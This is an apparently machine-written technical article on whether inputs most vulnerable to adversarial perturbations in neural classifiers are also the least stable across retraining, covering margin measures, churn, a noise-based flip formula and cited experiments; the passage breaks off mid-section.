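# Adversarial Vulnerability and Prediction Instability: Are the Most Fragile Inputs Also the Least Stable Under Retraining?

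## How fragility and instability are measured

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into "cat" or "ship", or patients into high or low risk. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn to sort from labelled examples. Adversarial vulnerability means that a small, deliberately computed change to an input, often too small to see, can make the network assign it to a different class. The change is called an adversarial perturbation. Prediction instability means that training the same network again, on the same data and with the same settings, produces a model that is about as accurate but gives different answers for some inputs.

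The most fragile inputs may also be the least stable under retraining. An input close to the boundary between two classes should be easy to push across it, and should also end up on the wrong side if retraining shifts the boundary slightly. To test this, researchers need to measure both how fragile each input is and how unstable its prediction is. There are several measures of each, and they can give conflicting results.

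### Distance to the boundary

For an input $x$ (for an image, the list of its pixel values), a network computes one number per class, the score or logit $Z_i(x)$. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{Z_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j(x)}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the highest score. The logit margin is the gap between the highest score and the second-highest. With two classes, a logit margin of 0 means a probability of 0.5 for each, and a logit margin of 2 means a probability of about 0.88 for the predicted class. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score.

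The input margin is the distance from $x$ to that boundary, or in other words the size of the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that changes the predicted class:

$$m(x) = \min \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that } x+\delta \text{ gets a different class from } x$$

A fragile input has a small input margin compared with other inputs. The margin depends on how the size of a change is measured. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) lists the usual measures: $L_0$ counts the pixels that change, $L_2$ is Euclidean distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel. An input can be fragile under one measure and not especially fragile under another.

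The margin of a misclassified image also depends on how a successful attack is defined. Carlini and Wagner count an attack as successful when the new class differs from the *correct* one, so an image that the network already gets wrong needs a change of zero. The definition above compares the new class with the *predicted* one, so the same image has some positive margin. Inputs whose predictions flip between runs are wrong in some of those runs, so giving every misclassified image a margin of zero builds some correlation with instability into the measurement.

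For a large network, finding the smallest perturbation exactly is usually out of reach, so researchers estimate it with an attack, an optimisation procedure that searches for a nearby input in another class. Carlini and Wagner's $L_2$ attack is a standard choice. It takes a target class $t$ and looks for a new input $x'$, with pixel values still in the legal range, that minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 \;+\; c\cdot\max\Big(0,\; \max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x')\Big)$$

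which is the form that *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives. The first term is a charge for distance. The second is a charge for however much the target class trails the leader, and it drops to zero as soon as the target class leads. From that point only distance counts, so the optimiser pulls $x'$ back towards $x$ until it rests just over the boundary.

The constant $c$ sets how much weight the attack gives to reaching the target class relative to keeping the perturbation small. If $c$ is too small, leaving the input unchanged minimizes the objective and the attack fails. If it is too large, the attack succeeds but may change the input more than necessary. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes a binary search over $c$ to address this. To measure the input margin, one repeats the attack, including this search, for every other class and takes the size of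 the smallest successful perturbation.

The distance an attack finds is an upper bound on the true margin, because the attack has produced an actual input in another class, but a closer one that the optimiser missed may exist. Carlini and Wagner contrast this with methods that prove a lower bound, which are sound but much harder to carry out, and they warn that an attack that often fails gives a bound of little use. Their test case was defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attacks succeeded on 100% of the images, which showed that the networks had looked robust only because the earlier attacks were weak. An attack that overestimates every margin by the same factor still ranks inputs correctly by fragility, but one that gets stuck on only some inputs ranks fragile inputs among the robust ones.

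A much cheaper estimate needs only gradients. Let $g(x)$ be the gap between the top score and the score of some rival class, and let $\nabla g(x)$ be its gradient, the list of rates at which the gap changes as each pixel changes. If the gap kept shrinking at its current rate, the shortest $L_2$ step that closes it would have length

$$\hat m(x) = \frac{g(x)}{\|\nabla g(x)\|_2}$$

and the smallest such value over all rivals is the estimate. For a linear classifier with weights $w$ it is exact: the smallest perturbation has length $|f(x)|/\|w\|$, which follows from the formula in *Adversarial Examples* (2017). For a network it is a guess that can err in either direction, because the slope changes along the way. *DeepFool* (2015) refines it by taking the step, working out the slope again at the new point, and repeating. The procedure is greedy, and it too may miss the smallest perturbation.

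The formula also shows why logit margin and input margin differ. Suppose two inputs both have a score gap of 2, but the gradient has length 4 at the first and 20 at the second. The estimated distances are then 0.5 and 0.1, so the second input is five times as fragile even though the network gives both the same odds.

### Change between runs

A run is one complete training of a model. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, describe why runs differ even when the settings are the same. The starting weights, the order of the training examples, and the flips and crops used to augment the images are all random. Some networks also have parts switched off at random during training. Finally, the software library that does the arithmetic on graphics processors gives slightly different results from one execution to the next, because allowing this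 variation makes it faster. In one test the difference was 0.003% of the output.

Researchers can also change the training sample by drawing a new one, resampling the old one or removing a single training point. This shows how much a prediction depends on which data were drawn, rather than on the randomness in training that comes from the seed. A method that reduces one kind of instability may not reduce the other. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026), bagging, which averages models trained on random resamples of the data, reduced changes in predicted class between training samples on every data split tested. Deep ensembles, which average models that differ only in their seed, did not do so consistently.

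The simplest measure of change is churn, the share of inputs whose predicted class differs between two models:

$$C(h_A,h_B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[h_A(x_i)\neq h_B(x_i)\right]$$

*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) defines churn as the share of inputs on which a model and its later update make different predictions, but the formula applies to any two training runs. The paper also shows that accuracy is a poor guide to churn. Suppose one model is right on 90% of inputs in a two-class task and another is right on 91%. If the second fixes some of the first one's mistakes and adds none, churn is 1%. If the two make their mistakes on entirely different inputs, churn is 19%.

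Churn is measured between two models, but measuring the instability of a single input requires many training runs. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) uses the share of runs that assign input $x$ to class $k$, written here as $q_k(x)$. The largest of these shares is the input's consensus-consistency, the share of runs that agree with the class predicted most often for $x$. Two new runs disagree about $x$ with probability $1-\sum_k q_k(x)^2$, and the average of this probability over all inputs is the expected churn.

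Prediction variance is the variance, across runs, of the probability that the model gives to a class. It does not take into account which class the model predicts. A small example with two classes and five runs per input shows how much this measure can differ from the others.

| Input | Probability of class 1 in five runs | Prediction variance | Pairs of runs that disagree | Consensus-consistency |
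|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.80, 0.40, 0.70, 0.45 | 0.0475 | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| B | 0.95, 0.60, 0.90, 0.55, 0.85 | 0.033 | 0 of 10 | 100% |
| C | 0.51, 0.49, 0.51, 0.49, 0.51 | 0.00012 | 6 of 10 | 60% |

For input A, the mean prediction is 0.65. The squared deviations add up to 0.19, and dividing by four (one less than the number of runs) gives a variance of 0.0475. Three runs put A in class 1 and two do not, so 3 × 2 = 6 of the ten possible pairs of runs disagree. The predictions for input B vary nearly as much, from 0.55 to 0.95, but they all stay above 0.5, so its class never changes. The predictions for input C barely vary, yet its runs disagree on the class as often as A's. A training method could therefore reduce prediction variance substantially without preventing any changes of class, or prevent changes of class without reducing the variance much. A claim that a method makes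 predictions "more stable" means little unless it is clear which measure it refers to.

Boundary displacement is how far the decision boundary near an input typically moves between training runs, in the same units as the input margin. It is harder to measure than churn because it requires an attack on the model from every run instead of one prediction from each. Other studies characterise an input using the internal layers of a single network, for instance by its prediction depth, which is roughly the layer after which the network's prediction stops changing.

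Calibration is a separate matter, though it often appears in the same tables of results. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. The usual score is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it:

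$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

If half of a model's predictions have confidence 0.9 and are correct 80% of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.6 and are correct 60% of the time, the ECE is 0.05. ECE is calculated from the predictions of a single training run, so a perfectly calibrated model can still change its predictions on many inputs after retraining.

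Churn is, however, linked to the calibration of the collection of runs as a whole. The collection is calibrated if, among the images that 30% of runs call "cat", 30% are cats, and the same holds for every other class and percentage. Jiang and colleagues proved that the expected disagreement between two runs then equals the average test error. They found this to be approximately true of several image classifiers, even when the two runs shared the same training data and differed only in seed. As a rough rule, a network of this kind with 5% error will have about 5% churn.

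### How much predictions move

Jordan (2023) made the largest measurement in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, training the same small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 and varying only the random seed. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of tiny colour images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and most of that spread was noise from the finite test set. Jordan estimates that the standard deviation would be about 0.03 points on an unlimited supply of similar images. Runs that did well on one half of the test images did almost no better than average on the other half.

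Predictions on single images can vary widely between runs. Test image 776 was classified correctly in 36.2% of runs, and image 796 in 60.7%, so two runs picked at random will disagree at least 46% of the time on the first and at least 48% on the second. Errors on the two images also seem nearly independent. If they were fully independent, 21.97% of runs should classify both correctly, and 21.83% did. Jordan found that of some 50 million pairs of test images, only five departed from independence by more than two percentage points. Accuracy can therefore hold steady while individual predictions change, because the gains and losses in each run nearly cancel over 10,000 images.

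These two images are not typical. Under Jordan's independence model, the spread in accuracy is 0.145 points, which means that on roughly 420 of the 10,000 images, one of two runs is right and the other is wrong. Most images get the same answer nearly every time, so it makes sense to ask what kinds of inputs make up the unstable minority.

Very small changes in training can make predictions unstable. Summers and Dinneen trained networks on CIFAR-10 while varying one source of randomness at a time, with 100 runs for each. Each source alone caused about as much disagreement as all of them together. Pairs of runs disagreed on 10.7% of test images when only the starting weights varied, 10.6% when only the data order did, 10.5% when only the hardware arithmetic did, and 10.7% when everything varied. When they changed only a single starting weight, by the smallest amount the computer can represent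 (roughly one part in ten billion), pairs still disagreed on 10.6% of images. In one such pair, accuracy differed by more than ten points after three passes through the data, though both networks finished at about 90%.

In linear models, the same one-bit change altered no test predictions, but adding a single hidden layer was enough to make predictions unstable. Averaging removed much of this instability, reducing disagreement to 6.9% between ensembles of two networks and 4.1% between ensembles of five. This makes averaging a baseline for more sophisticated methods of stabilizing predictions.

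Jordan repeated the experiment by multiplying one weight by 1.001. After 128 passes through the data, pairs of networks that differed only in this change disagreed on 5.14% of test images, against 5.19% for pairs with entirely different seeds. In short training runs, the change caused less disagreement than different seeds did (7.0–7.5% against about 8.5%). So the result holds for networks trained to convergence, but less well for those stopped early. Summers and Dinneen's own data also include an exception on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are easy for networks to classify, where the one-bit change produced only about half as much disagreement as full randomness (0.30% against 0.56%).

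The effect of a small change to a network depends heavily on when in training it is made. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network at a chosen point in training, changed one copy slightly, and continued training both with identical randomness. Changing one weight at the very start was enough to make the copies reach different solutions. As little as 0.5% of the way through training, the same changes had far less effect. Summers and Dinneen still saw nearly full variability when they introduced randomness after 50 of 500 passes. This may be because their randomness continued until the end of training, whereas Kwok and colleagues changed the network only once.

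Pre-trained networks, which have had long general training before being adapted to a task, start out orders of magnitude more stable in Kwok and colleagues' measurements. But more pre-training does not always help. It made later adaptation less stable for the language model BERT on some tasks and for the language model OLMo on mathematics problems. On the conference poster for the same work, Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues report that extra pre-training cut the stability of an image model by a factor of ten. Stability in these results refers to loss barriers, meaning how much the training error rises along the straight line between two sets of weights. Two networks with no barrier between them can still differ on individual examples, so these results are at best indirect evidence about churn.

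Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, counted changed predictions. They took a language model of 77 million parameters partway through pre-training, perturbed its weights by about $10^{-5}$, and continued training both versions on the same data. In the worst case, starting from the most sensitive point they found, the two versions disagreed about the most likely next word-piece in 35.7% of positions after 200 steps, although their average error stayed nearly the same. When the perturbation came at a late, stable point, disagreement was only 1–1.5% after 1,000 steps, and in a model of 1.5 billion parameters it was about 2.3%. They report that the changes concentrate where the model was nearly undecided, as a boundary account would predict. However, they measured this by the gap between the model's scores and did not test how small a change to the *input*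 would have flipped those predictions.

The difference between variance and changes of class matters in practice in medicine. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, retrained risk models 100 times and recorded, for each patient, the width of the range that holds the middle 95% of the predicted risks and the share of pairs of runs that fall on opposite sides of the treatment threshold. In simulated data with a threshold near 0.53, a two-layer network trained on fresh samples of 500 patients gave ranges 0.49 wide for patients whose true risk was between 0.4 and 0.5, and 40% of pairs disagreed. For patients with a true risk between 0.2 and 0.3, the ranges were nearly as wide, at 0.41, but only 2% of pairs disagreed because those ranges lay mostly on one side of the threshold, as with input B in the table above.

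Miller and Blume's figures only partly support their conclusion that the seed alone can cause variability "comparable" to that from resampling the whole training set. For the same network and the same 0.4–0.5 risk group, the seed alone gave a width of 0.137 with 500 training patients, against 0.491 for resampling. With 5,000 patients, the widths were closer, at 0.093 and 0.154. Logistic regression with a deterministic fitting routine did not vary when the data stayed fixed, and it was about as accurate overall as the network. In real records of heart-attack patients, where 7% died within 30 days and the treatment threshold was also near 7%, the networks' predictions varied most for high-risk patients. Those patients were far enough above the threshold that much of the variation changed no decision.

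## Why inputs near a decision boundary should change between runs

Miller and Blume's simulated patients showed that whether a prediction flips depends on both how far its average score is from a tie and how much the score varies between runs. A short calculation shows how the two combine, and when the inputs easiest to attack are also the ones whose predictions flip under retraining.

### From noisy scores to changed classes

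Take a classifier with two classes, A and B, and let $g_r(x)$ be the score of A minus the score of B in run $r$. The run predicts A when this gap is positive and B when it is negative. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) treats training as drawing a function at random and studies how such gaps are distributed. In that spirit, write

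$$g_r(x) = \bar g(x) + \varepsilon_r(x)$$

where $\bar g(x)$ is the mean gap over all possible runs and $\varepsilon_r(x)$ is noise with mean zero and standard deviation $s(x)$. Suppose the mean gap is positive. A run then predicts B exactly when its noise is more negative than $-\bar g(x)$. If the noise follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the probability that a run lands on the other side of the boundary from the mean is

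$$p(x) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|\bar g(x)|}{s(x)}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Two independent runs disagree when one lands on each side, which has probability $2p(1-p)$.

| Mean gap in units of noise, $\lvert\bar g\rvert/s$ | Chance that a run lands on the other side, $p$ | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 42.7% |
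| 1 | 15.9% | 26.7% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.27% |

Churn is the average of the last column over all inputs, so nearly all of it should come from inputs within two or three noise units of a tie.

The formula is exact for one kind of model. *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) studies models that developers randomise on purpose, so that nobody can infer from the model whether a particular person's record was in the training data. One method fits a logistic regression, which scores an input by a weighted sum of its features, and then adds Gaussian noise of scale $\sigma$ to every weight. The noise in the score is then also Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sigma\|x\|$, where $\|x\|$ is the Euclidean length of the input's feature vector. Because the noise grows with $\|x\|$, an input with a large score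 can still change class often if $\|x\|$ is also large. The paper's disagreement score is $4p(1-p)$, twice the probability in the table, so it equals 1 when both classes are equally likely.

With more than two classes, a weaker statement holds without any assumption about the noise. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove that a prediction can flip only if its logit margin is at most $\sqrt 2$ times the length of the change in the list of class scores. A flip requires the gap between the top score and another score to shrink by at least the margin. A change of a given length can shrink that gap by at most $\sqrt 2$ times the length, which happens when the top score falls and the other rises by the same amount. For example, an input with a logit margin of 2 cannot change class unless the change in its scores has a length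 of at least 1.41. Kalita and Singh apply this to mild changes of the input, such as small rotations and blurring, but their proof only compares two lists of scores, so it also covers two training runs.

Prediction variance should also peak near the boundary, but for a different reason. Softmax shrinks the same score noise more when the prediction is confident. In the two-class case, a small change in the gap changes the probability $q$ of class A by about $q(1-q)$ times that amount. If the noise in the gap has a standard deviation of 0.5 everywhere, the probability has a standard deviation of about 0.125 at a tie and 0.023 at a gap of 3, where $q$ is 0.95.

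### From score gaps to distances

An attacker's task depends on distance in input space, so the formula needs translating. Let $d(x)$ be the input margin of $x$ measured to the average boundary, where $\bar g = 0$. If the mean gap closes at a constant rate on the way there, its size equals distance times slope, $|\bar g(x)| = d(x)\,\|\nabla \bar g(x)\|$. Substituting this gives

$$p(x) = \Phi\left(-\frac{d(x)}{t(x)}\right), \qquad t(x) = \frac{s(x)}{\|\nabla \bar g(x)\|}$$

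The new quantity $t$ is the boundary displacement. The same amount of score noise moves the boundary farther where the slope of the gap is shallower, just as the same rise in water level moves the shoreline farther on a flat beach than on a steep one.

Tumer and Ghosh (1999) derived the same relation for an input with a single feature in *Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification*. They approximated the class probabilities near the ideal boundary by straight lines and found that a classifier's boundary is offset from the ideal one by the difference between the two classes' errors, divided by the difference between the lines' slopes. If the two errors are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the boundary's position has variance $2\sigma^2$ divided by the squared slope difference.

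Fragility depends on $d$ alone, and instability depends on $d/t$. If $t$ is the same for every input, the two rankings are identical. If $t$ varies, they order two inputs differently whenever the input with the larger $d$ has a $t$ that is larger by an even greater factor. Most test sets contain many inputs with similar values of $d$, so even modest variation in $t$ will reorder some of them.

Suppose one input has $d = 0.1$ and $t = 0.05$. It lies two displacements from the boundary, so a run puts it on the other side 2.3% of the time. Another input, with $d = 0.3$ and $t = 0.3$, lies only one displacement away, so a run puts it on the other side 15.9% of the time. An attacker can flip the first input with a perturbation a third as large, yet retraining flips it about a seventh as often. Some real images are also easy to attack but stable under retraining, while others are hard to attack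 but unstable.

For a given mean gap and score noise, a steeper slope makes an input more fragile but no less stable. The two inputs from the earlier example had a score gap of 2 and gradients of length 4 and 20, so their estimated distances were 0.5 and 0.1. If those are mean gaps and the score noise is 1 at both inputs, the boundary displacements are 0.25 and 0.05. Both inputs are two displacements from the boundary, so both flip in 2.3% of runs even though one is five times as fragile. The steeper slope brings the boundary closer but reduces its movement between runs by the same factor. A smaller mean gap, however, increases both fragility and instability. This is a reason to expect logit margins to track instability better than input margins do. Logit margins need only the score noise $s$ to be uniform across inputs, whereas input margins need the ratio of noise to slope to be uniform.

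The constant-rate assumption holds exactly only for linear models. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) uses a more cautious version, in which the distance within which the prediction is safe is controlled by the logit margin divided by the local Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate of change near the input. Kim and Kratsios (2026), in *Scalar Smoothness Is One Point on a Besov Spectrum*, measured how far the margins of CIFAR-10 networks depart from a straight line as the input moves. Across six training recipes, these departures differed by a factor of 1.2 to 1.3 over large steps but by a factor of more than ten over small steps. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found that the training method affected boundary distance and curvature much more than architecture or test accuracy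 did. The formula may therefore work well for one network and badly for another that is equally accurate.

### Why the boundary moves more where data are scarce

A linear model shows why $t$ should not be uniform. Suppose the gap is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ and each run fits the weights by least squares to a fresh sample of $n$ examples. The two features are uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the labels scatter around the true line with standard deviation $\sigma$. The textbook formula for the uncertainty of a fitted value then gives, approximately,

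$$s(x) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{1 + x_1^2 + x_2^2}$$

Let the average weights be $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = b = 0$, so the average boundary is the vertical line $x_1 = 0$ and the slope is 1 everywhere. The boundary displacement then equals $s(x)$. Suppose $\sigma/\sqrt n = 0.1$ and two inputs are both 0.3 from the boundary. The input at $(0.3,\ 0)$, in the middle of the data, has a displacement of 0.10 and changes sides in 0.2% of runs. The input at $(0.3,\ 5)$, five standard deviations up the boundary, has a displacement of 0.51 and changes sides in 28% of runs.

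The data hold the line in place where they are dense, but a small error in its angle moves its ends a long way. The two inputs are equally fragile and have the same average score gap under the linear model, so neither margin distinguishes them.

This calculation concerns runs that differ in their training sample. With the data fixed, least squares has one solution, so the boundary does not move. A neural network's boundary can move when only the seed changes, and we have some reason to expect a similar pattern there. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) starts from the observation that a model's weights can change a lot while its predictions on the given dataset hardly change. Training constrains the function directly where there are examples and only indirectly elsewhere.

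In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022), Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues studied how networks classify the space between examples. They picked three CIFAR-10 training images at random and recorded the class that a network assigned to 2,500 points on the plane through them. Their reproducibility score is the share of points on which two trained networks agree, averaged over 500 such planes. Plots of the planes looked very similar between runs of one architecture, but differed clearly between convolutional networks and other designs.

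| Network | Agreement between runs, standard training (SGD) | Agreement between runs, with SAM | Test accuracy, SGD | Test accuracy, with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.7% | 87.2% | 95.3% | 95.7% |
| VGG | 80.9% | 84.2% | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Vision transformer | 75.1% | 75.2% | 75.5% | 74.7% |
| MLP-Mixer | 66.5% | 68.1% | 82.0% | 82.2% |

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also fit the data well. It raised agreement for all four networks, though barely for the transformer.

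The ResNet-18 runs disagreed on about 16% of points in these planes. By the rough rule that churn matches test error, two such networks would disagree on only about 5% of test images. Predictions therefore change between runs considerably more often at points between images than on the images themselves. This could be because the boundary moves farther there, or because the points are closer to it, since a plane through images of different classes has to contain boundaries. The score cannot distinguish these explanations because it counts agreements and does not measure how far a boundary moved.

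Somepalli and colleagues also varied the width of a ResNet-18 trained with 20% of its labels deliberately wrong. Very narrow and very wide networks drew similar boundaries in every run. At an intermediate width, where the network had barely enough capacity to fit its training data, the class regions broke up into many small fragments that differed between runs. Mislabelled images lay just inside the region of their assigned class in those networks, but well inside it in wide networks. Across whole networks from that intermediate width upwards, smaller typical distances to the boundary went with less reproducible boundaries. However, these distances were averaged over random directions, in which the boundary is much farther away than in the direction an attack finds. *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* (2024) closely reproduced the fragmentation pattern, and the number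 of fragments rose and fell with test error.

The ruler picture may fail for inputs very far from real images. When Somepalli and colleagues shuffled the pixels of their images or drew pixels at random, networks assigned large areas to one or a few classes, with hardly any boundaries. They prove that a sufficiently smooth network must give nearly the same output for almost all random-pixel images. Such an input can be far from every boundary, so a lack of nearby training data doesn't necessarily make its prediction unstable.

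### Why one run gives a poor estimate of the margin

The formula uses the distance to the average boundary, but an attack on a single network measures the distance to that network's own boundary, which includes the noise of its run. Suppose an input's score gap in one run is two noise units. If mean gaps are spread evenly near the boundary, the gap in the next run will be centred on the observed value with variance $2s^2$, because both runs contribute noise. The next run then disagrees with probability $\Phi(-2/\sqrt 2)$, or 7.9%. If the *mean* gap were two units, two runs would disagree only 4.4% of the time. The first rate is higher because some inputs with a large gap in one run have a smaller mean gap that noise increased in that run.

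One run ranks inputs least accurately near a decision boundary, where most flips occur. If the mean gaps in a group of inputs vary by about as much as the noise, the gaps from one run have a correlation of only 0.71 with the mean gaps. Averaging ten runs raises the correlation to 0.95. One run ranks inputs far from any boundary well enough because the noise is small by comparison, but those inputs hardly ever flip.

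Distances have a further problem because they are never negative. An input that lies exactly on the average boundary has $d = 0$ and changes class as often as any input can. But each run's boundary lies to one side of it, at an average distance of $0.8t$, so the more the boundary moves, the more robust this input looks in a typical run. To avoid this, one has to average the signed gaps or attack the average of the models, because averaging unsigned distances over many runs still gives about $0.8t$.

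Tumer and Ghosh show that averaging the outputs of $N$ classifiers with independent errors divides the variance of the boundary's position by $N$, and so divides $t$ by $\sqrt N$. When inputs lie evenly on both sides of the boundary, churn shrinks by the same factor. Summers and Dinneen's measurements allow a rough check. Their single networks disagreed 10.7% of the time, so the formula predicts 7.6% disagreement between ensembles of two and 4.8% between ensembles of five. The measured rates were 6.9% and 4.1%, slightly lower than predicted.

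### A test on quantised reward models

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tested the flip formula directly on a different kind of noise, which comes from quantising a reward model. A reward model is a neural network that scores how good an answer is, and developers use it to choose between a language model's answers. To save memory, they often quantise it, which means rounding its weights to 4 bits instead of the usual 16. Here the score gap is the difference between two answers' scores, and a flip means that the quantised model prefers the answer that the original ranked lower. The noise scale $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the change in the gap across all comparisons.

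Quantisation changed between 1.1% and 12.3% of decisions on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers. In one case, 119 decisions changed, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better, so accuracy fell by only 0.03 points. Gains and losses nearly cancelled under retraining too.

As the formula predicts, most flips occurred near a tie, with 88.9% to 100% falling within two noise units of one across 30 combinations of model and rounding method. Often few comparisons were in that range, so it held a disproportionate share of the flips. With NF4 rounding, 24.9% of the smallest model's comparisons accounted for 97.7% of its flips, and 7.0% of the largest model's comparisons accounted for all of its flips. The larger models flipped less mainly because fewer of their comparisons were that close to a tie.

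The margin also helped predict which comparisons would flip. When one comparison that flipped was paired at random with one that did not, the one that flipped had the smaller margin 92.7% of the time (an AUC of 0.927). On a second set, of mathematics problems with persuasive wrong answers, the AUC was 0.981. AUC depends only on the order of the margins, and dividing every margin within one model by the same $\sigma$ does not change that order, so these figures support the use of the margin but not the bell curve.

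The bell curve did worse on the number of flips, predicting too many in all 30 settings, typically by 20–45%. For the smallest model under NF4, with $\sigma$ estimated on separate pairs, it predicted a flip rate of 11.8%, and the observed rate was 7.5%. Shewale and colleagues leave the excess unexplained. Shrinking margins may explain part of it. Simple rounding reduced the smallest model's margins by about 40% on the mathematics problems, and shrinkage increases $\sigma$ without reversing any decision. But a version of the formula that allowed for shrinkage predicted new flips better in only 17 of the 30 settings. The remaining noise also had heavier tails than a bell curve. Such noise produces many tiny changes and a few huge ones, so it causes fewer flips at moderate margins than bell-curve noise with the same standard deviation.

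For some generative judges, the formula erred in the other direction, predicting too few flips in two of six settings. These judges are general language models that answer "A" or "B" when shown two answers, and the gap is the difference between their scores for the two letters. In the worse setting, the formula predicted that 23.6% of decisions would change, but 37.6% did. Many of the changed decisions were three to five noise units from a tie, where a Gaussian would produce almost no flips.

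On similar data, measuring churn on a few hundred examples gave better estimates than the formula, with an average error of 0.99 points against 2.35. The formula did better when the data changed. When fitted on RewardBench and applied to the mathematics problems, it was off by 0.59 points, while reusing the RewardBench churn rate was off by 3.40. An ordinary logistic curve that predicts churn from the size of the margin transferred about as well as the formula.

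This study examines logit margins and the rounding of weights rather than attacks and retraining. Quantisation slightly changes a finished model, whereas retraining produces a new one, and the noise from retraining may vary far more from input to input. The results support the first formula, which is expressed in score gaps, but they do not test the step from score gaps to distances in input space.

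### When a logit margin can stand in for an input margin

Computing a logit margin takes one evaluation of the network, while computing an input margin takes an attack, so it would be convenient to use logit margins instead. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a network margin-consistent if both margins rank all inputs in the same order. They prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every perturbation size, some cut-off on the logit margin separates the inputs whose predictions an attack of that size can change from those whose predictions it cannot.

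They then measured how closely real networks meet the condition, using an attack that searches for the closest boundary point in $L_\infty$ distance. Their measure, Kendall's $\tau$, is the share of input pairs that the two margins rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. In 30 of 32 networks trained on CIFAR-10 or its 100-class counterpart, $\tau$ was between 0.68 and 0.85, so the margins agreed on roughly 84–93% of pairs. The other two networks, with $\tau$ of 0.28 and 0.43, were trained with methods designed to enlarge input margins directly.

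Ngnawé and colleagues suggest a geometric explanation. The last layer of a network is linear, so the logit margin is nearly proportional to the distance from the boundary in that layer's input space. If the earlier layers stretch distances by about the same factor around every input, ranking inputs by logit margin gives nearly the same order as ranking them by distance from the boundary in pixel space. In the flip formula, the slope is then about the same everywhere, so boundary displacement varies only with the score noise. Putting an upper limit on the slope is not enough to make it uniform, because it can still vary below that limit.

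All 32 networks were trained to resist attacks. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that in ordinary networks nearly every input is close to a boundary, and they did not test whether the logit margin correctly ranks inputs by these small distances. They also warn that very long training may weaken the link between logit margin and distance, because it pushes the internal representations of a class towards a single point and erases differences in distance between its members. Most measurements of churn come from ordinary networks, so a correlation there between logit margin and instability does not establish that attack distance correlates with instability.

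## Experiments comparing attack distance with change under retraining

Two studies, both by researchers at Google, ranked the images in standard datasets by attack distance and measured how much each image's predictions changed with further training or between separate runs. Attack distance is the size of the smallest perturbation that an attack finds, and it is the usual estimate of the input margin. In both studies, images with smaller attack distances tended to have less stable predictions. Both measured changes in predicted probabilities, which shift more easily when the network's confidence is low, and neither counted changes in the predicted class.

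### Holdout retraining

In *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019) studied how well each example represents its dataset. They scored every example in five ways and checked whether the scores agreed, rather than defining "well represented" in advance. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes).

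Their first score was attack distance, measured mainly with Carlini and Wagner's $L_2$ attack. They compared the new class with the network's original prediction, so a misclassified image did not automatically get a distance of zero.

Their second score, holdout retraining, takes three steps. One trains a network in the usual way and records its class probabilities $p$ for an example in its training set. One then continues training the same network on separate data that do not include the example, with a smaller learning rate, until the training error stops falling. Finally, one records the new probabilities $q$ and computes the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

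$$D(p,q) = \sum_k (p_k - q_k)\,\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

A large value means that the prediction changed a lot once the network was no longer trained on the example. The score makes sense only for examples the network has trained on, so to score the test images, Carlini and colleagues trained on them and fine-tuned on the usual training images.

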